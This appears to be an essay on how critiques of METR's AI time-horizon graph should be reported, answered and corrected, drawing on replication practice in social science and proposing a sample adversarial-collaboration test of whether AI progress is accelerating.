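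Adding up the delays would be a mistake here, because the rows concern different quantities, and even corrections to the same quantity can overlap. An analyst who wants a total has to run the analysis with the corrections combined. Barry's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show such an overlap. Adjusting for noise in the human times cut its 12-hour horizon by 36%, and dropping the public tasks cut it by 40%. Applying one reduction after the other would give 4 hours 35 minutes, but when Barry made both changes at once he got 5 hours 20 minutes. The combined delay is 5 months, while adding the separate delays gives 6.

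### Headlines

A critic who writes that "the graph is wrong" may mean that the level is wrong, that the slope is wrong, or that people draw conclusions the graph cannot support. Readers tend to assume the critic means the slope, since the graph is famous for its trend.

In the title of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss also makes a claim about the level, that 80% horizons are "an order of magnitude off". Moss says in the summary that this moves timelines by no more than about a year. When Witkin writes that the graph "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, he is objecting mainly to one use of the graph.

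In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes all three claims under one headline when he compares the charts with OpenAI's and Google's records. Someone who sees only the headline would not guess that he concedes that the charts "may be narrowly correct" as measurements of a benchmark.

An analyst can avoid overstating the results in a headline by writing it from a single row of the table and naming the quantity, the size of the change and its effect on the forecast date. Moss's row gives "METR's 80% horizons may be eight times too long, which would delay forecasts by about a year". The word "may" is necessary because the estimate treats the human times as exact. Barry's row has no doubling time, so a headline based on it can't say that progress is slower than METR thinks. ErnestScribbler's subtitle already avoids overstating the results: "The doubling time is robust, though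 the exact time horizons are not".

### Replies open to the original authors

The original authors can answer a reanalysis in five main ways, and each answer is a claim that someone can check.

| Reply | Test | Example | What the authors need to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error is real, and we have corrected it | Rerun the corrected code and see whether the discrepancy disappears | The *AI 2027* team's repair of its formula for research speed-up | The cause, with old and new results side by side |
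| The error is real but immaterial | Carry the correction through to the quantity in dispute | The logistic curve criticised in *How to game the METR plot*, since other curves give a similar trend | The size of the effect on that quantity, and how large an effect would matter |
| The reanalysis lacks power | Check how large a difference it could have detected | Kwa's answer to the refit on private tasks alone | An interval or a simulation, and the data that would be enough |
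| It estimates something else | Write out both quantities and ask whether both results could be true | The horizon relative to human success in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* | Which of the two the forecast depends on |
| It misreads the method | Find the disputed step in the code | Moss's description of METR's 80% horizon, which Moss withdrew | The passage or line of code, and a rerun with the misreading removed |

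Authors who call an error immaterial should name the decision they have in mind, since the same error can matter for one plan and not for another. They also need to address the quantity the critic questioned. If the critic says that a particular horizon is too long, showing that the doubling time is unchanged does not answer the criticism.

A study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, is about 80% at the usual 5% significance level if the difference is 2.8 times its standard error. METR's original interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.17 doublings a year. Multiplying that by Kwa's factor of 6.9 for the private tasks gives about 1.2. The refit could therefore reliably detect only a difference of at least about 3.4 doublings a year, nearly twice the published growth rate of 1.8. Even if AI had made no progress on these tasks, the refit would probably not have detected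 the difference from the published rate.

If the original authors reject every reanalysis for lack of power without saying how many tasks would be enough, nobody can test their claim.

A critic's result can still hold even if the critic misread the method. Moss's 5-minute estimate came from a separate statistical model, so it was unaffected when Moss withdrew the description of METR's method. The authors still have to explain why the two estimates differ, and if a careful reader misunderstood their text, they should probably rewrite it.

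The reply that a reanalysis estimates a different quantity can be correct even when the critic's estimate is more useful. For example, METR could fairly answer Naam that its chart measures performance on benchmark tasks, but a reader who wants to know what AI agents can do at OpenAI would still do better to start from OpenAI's records.

### Whether critics should contact the authors first

In 2014 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published a commentary called "A New Etiquette for Replication", which proposed rules requiring anyone who repeats a study to contact its original author. He hoped that journals and reviewers would eventually enforce them. The statistician Gelman (2014) replied that contact should be encouraged but not required. He pointed out that referees and editors criticise papers without visiting the authors' laboratories, and said that critics of published work should have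 the same freedom. He had just received helpful comments from a survey researcher in time to change a forthcoming paper.

For reanalyses of AI trends, Gelman's position seems better. A rule that critics must wait for an answer would let the original authors delay criticism, and forecasts of AI progress go out of date within months. Contact with METR's staff clearly helped Moss, but a short deadline for replies would keep most of that benefit. *Asking for materials and data*, from the open-research network FORRT, includes a model letter that tells the authors the result and invites comments for publication alongside it.

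The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, routinely contacts the original authors but gives them no veto. Brodeur (2024), who chairs the institute, describes the procedure. The institute excludes the original authors' friends, colleagues and recent collaborators. Its analysts write a plan beforehand but choose their own checks, and they may remain anonymous. The chair reviews their report and sends it to the original authors, who can respond. The institute then releases the report and any response together, whether or not the original result held up.

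### What mass reproduction has found

The institute's largest set of results so far covers 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, from journals that require authors to share data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) reports that analysts could reproduce 85% of the published results from the shared files. When they made other reasonable choices with the same data, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The median reanalysis gave an effect 99% as large as the published one.

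A result can therefore lose statistical significance while its size hardly changes, which is a good reason to report how much a doubling time changes instead of whether it "survives". Only 45% of estimates held up when analysts changed how they measured the outcome, compared with 78% when they changed how they measured the main explanatory variable. For METR's data, the closest equivalent to a new outcome measure is a new definition of the horizon, and reanalyses that redefine the horizon have also produced some of the largest differences.

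Analysts also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting trivial problems such as missing packages. Many of these studies presumably passed the reproduction test, as METR's code would have before METR corrected the regularisation mistake. Rewriting the code in other software was a stricter check. Analysts tried this 23 times and found major differences for three studies and minor ones for ten.

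More experienced analysts found lower rates of robustness, so a beginner's finding that a result is robust is weaker evidence than an expert's. The institute also warns its analysts against "reverse specification searching", or trying many alternatives and reporting only those that make the original result vanish. Publishing every specification protects against both this and selective reporting by the original authors.

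The exchanges went better than public arguments might suggest. About 95% of the authors contacted responded. Of those, 59% gave informal feedback, 30% sent a formal reply, and the rest sent brief notes or said they could not respond. Around two-thirds of the analysts said the contact had improved their reports, and some disagreement remained for only 23% of the articles. Brodeur et al. caution that the journals they studied have unusually strict rules on sharing data and that the articles were not a random sample, so these rates are probably better than in social science as a whole. Exchanges about AI forecasts may also go worse, because they usually happen in public from the start and nobody reviews the tone of a forum post.

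### How seldom people cite rebuttals

A good reanalysis may have little effect if readers of the original never see it. Banobi, Branch and Hilborn (2011) studied seven prominent fisheries papers and the 24 rebuttals to them. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* gives their counts as 2,982 citations for the originals (an average of 426 each) and 323 for the rebuttals (13 each). Per year, the originals received 17 times as many citations as the rebuttals.

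This is a small sample from one field. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on?* (2011) notes that all seven papers appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so their high citation counts are unsurprising. A citation also does not show that the citing author believes the disputed claim. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined a 2006 paper known for projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. Rebuttals of the projection had almost no effect on how often scientists cited the paper, but only 11% of the 664 citing papers Branch analysed mentioned 2048, and most cited the paper for its other findings.

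METR's chart probably has less of this protection. People mostly share it for the trend and the dates it implies, and the reanalyses examine both. The obvious remedy is to put the criticism where readers of the original will see it. FORRT's *Communicating and Publishing* recommends posting a comment on PubPeer, a site whose browser plug-in alerts people when a paper they are reading has comments. METR could do more by adding a dated list of outside reanalyses to its tracker, with a reply to each.

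### Agreeing on the test beforehand

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a test together and state in advance which results would count against each side. FORRT's *Handbook for Reproduction and Replication Studies* covers this before the analysis. The order matters because once the results are in, each side can find a reason why the test was unfair.

The dispute over the shape of METR's trend would suit this method. Moss's straight line reaches a one-month 50% horizon in September 2028, and the accelerating quadratic curve reaches it in November 2027. If a month is 730 hours, the straight line gives a horizon of about 145 hours in November 2027, a fifth of the quadratic's. The curves separate slowly at first, so a test this year would probably not settle the dispute. If the gap on a log scale grows with the square of the time since December 2025, when Moss's data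 end, the two horizons will differ by a factor of 1.5 in December 2026.

Measuring a 730-hour horizon directly would take tasks that occupy people for months. Fortunately, the two curves also predict different success rates on shorter tasks. With a typical slope of b = 0.6, an AI model with a 145-hour horizon should pass 80% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 730-hour horizon should pass 94%. A draft agreement could then read:

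1. Kwa, who expected a straight or slightly bent line to fit best, argues for steady growth, and Lifland, who defends shrinking doubling times, argues for acceleration. A referee without ties to METR or the *AI 2027* team runs the analysis.
2. The referee selects 36 private tasks from different families, with measured human times of about 30 hours, and has someone check that each one is solvable.
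3. The public AI model with the highest ECI score on 30 November 2027 attempts each task once.
4. At least 34 successes count for acceleration, and 30 or fewer count for steady growth. Anything between gives no verdict.
5. Both sides deposit the forecast they will adopt after each outcome, and the referee publishes the result whatever it is.

The thresholds come from comparing how likely each result is under the two predictions. Getting 34 successes is about 22 times as likely under acceleration as under steady growth, and getting 30 is about 11 times as likely under steady growth as under acceleration. If growth is steady, the test gives the right verdict 75% of the time and no verdict 23% of the time. If growth is accelerating, it gives the right verdict 63% of the time and no verdict 35% of the time. The risk of a wrong verdict is about 2% in both cases.

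These odds assume that both sides accept the 80% and 94% predictions, and reaching that agreement would be the hardest part of the negotiation. Moss's intervals for the two curves overlap by several months, and a different slope would change both predictions. The check for faulty tasks also matters, because with three impossible tasks even a perfect AI model could not reach 34.

The test would also be expensive. Three successful human attempts at each of 36 tasks would take about 3,240 hours, more than the 2,529 hours spent on METR's entire original study. At METR's old rates of $50 to $100 an hour, that is $162,000 to $324,000 before bonuses and failed attempts. Having experts estimate the human times would save most of the money, but the losing side could then attribute the result to errors in the estimates.

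### Corrections

When authors accept that a number was wrong, they should record the date, the cause, the old value and the new one where readers of the number will see them. METR does much of this. Its tracker has a dated update log, and Barry's note on the regularisation mistake charts the old and corrected horizons of every AI model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the old and new doubling times side by side, so anyone who sees 165 days in an older article and 131 in a newer one can find out why they differ.

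Critics have the same duty. In the discussion of Moss's post, Barry first got the direction of his result wrong, and a reader asked whether the horizons in his chart were actually twice METR's. He changed the word, marked the edit and thanked the reader. Half of METR's figure and double it are two doublings apart, or almost nine months of progress, so the slip was larger than it looks. Moss opens the post with a note of what the update added and thanks Kwa for the suggestion. The post also needed a note there about the withdrawn description of METR's method, because a correction belongs next to the original error as well as in the comments.

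Logs help only people who check them, and many people copy a figure once and never return. If a forecaster started from a recent horizon that METR later lowered by 20%, the forecast date would be about six weeks too early, and nothing in the spreadsheet would show it. METR could write to the forecasting teams it knows use its series and let others subscribe to a feed of corrections. People who reuse the numbers can help by printing the version and download date beside each one. News outlets rarely do this, which may be why Newsroom America attached a later doubling time to METR's original chart.
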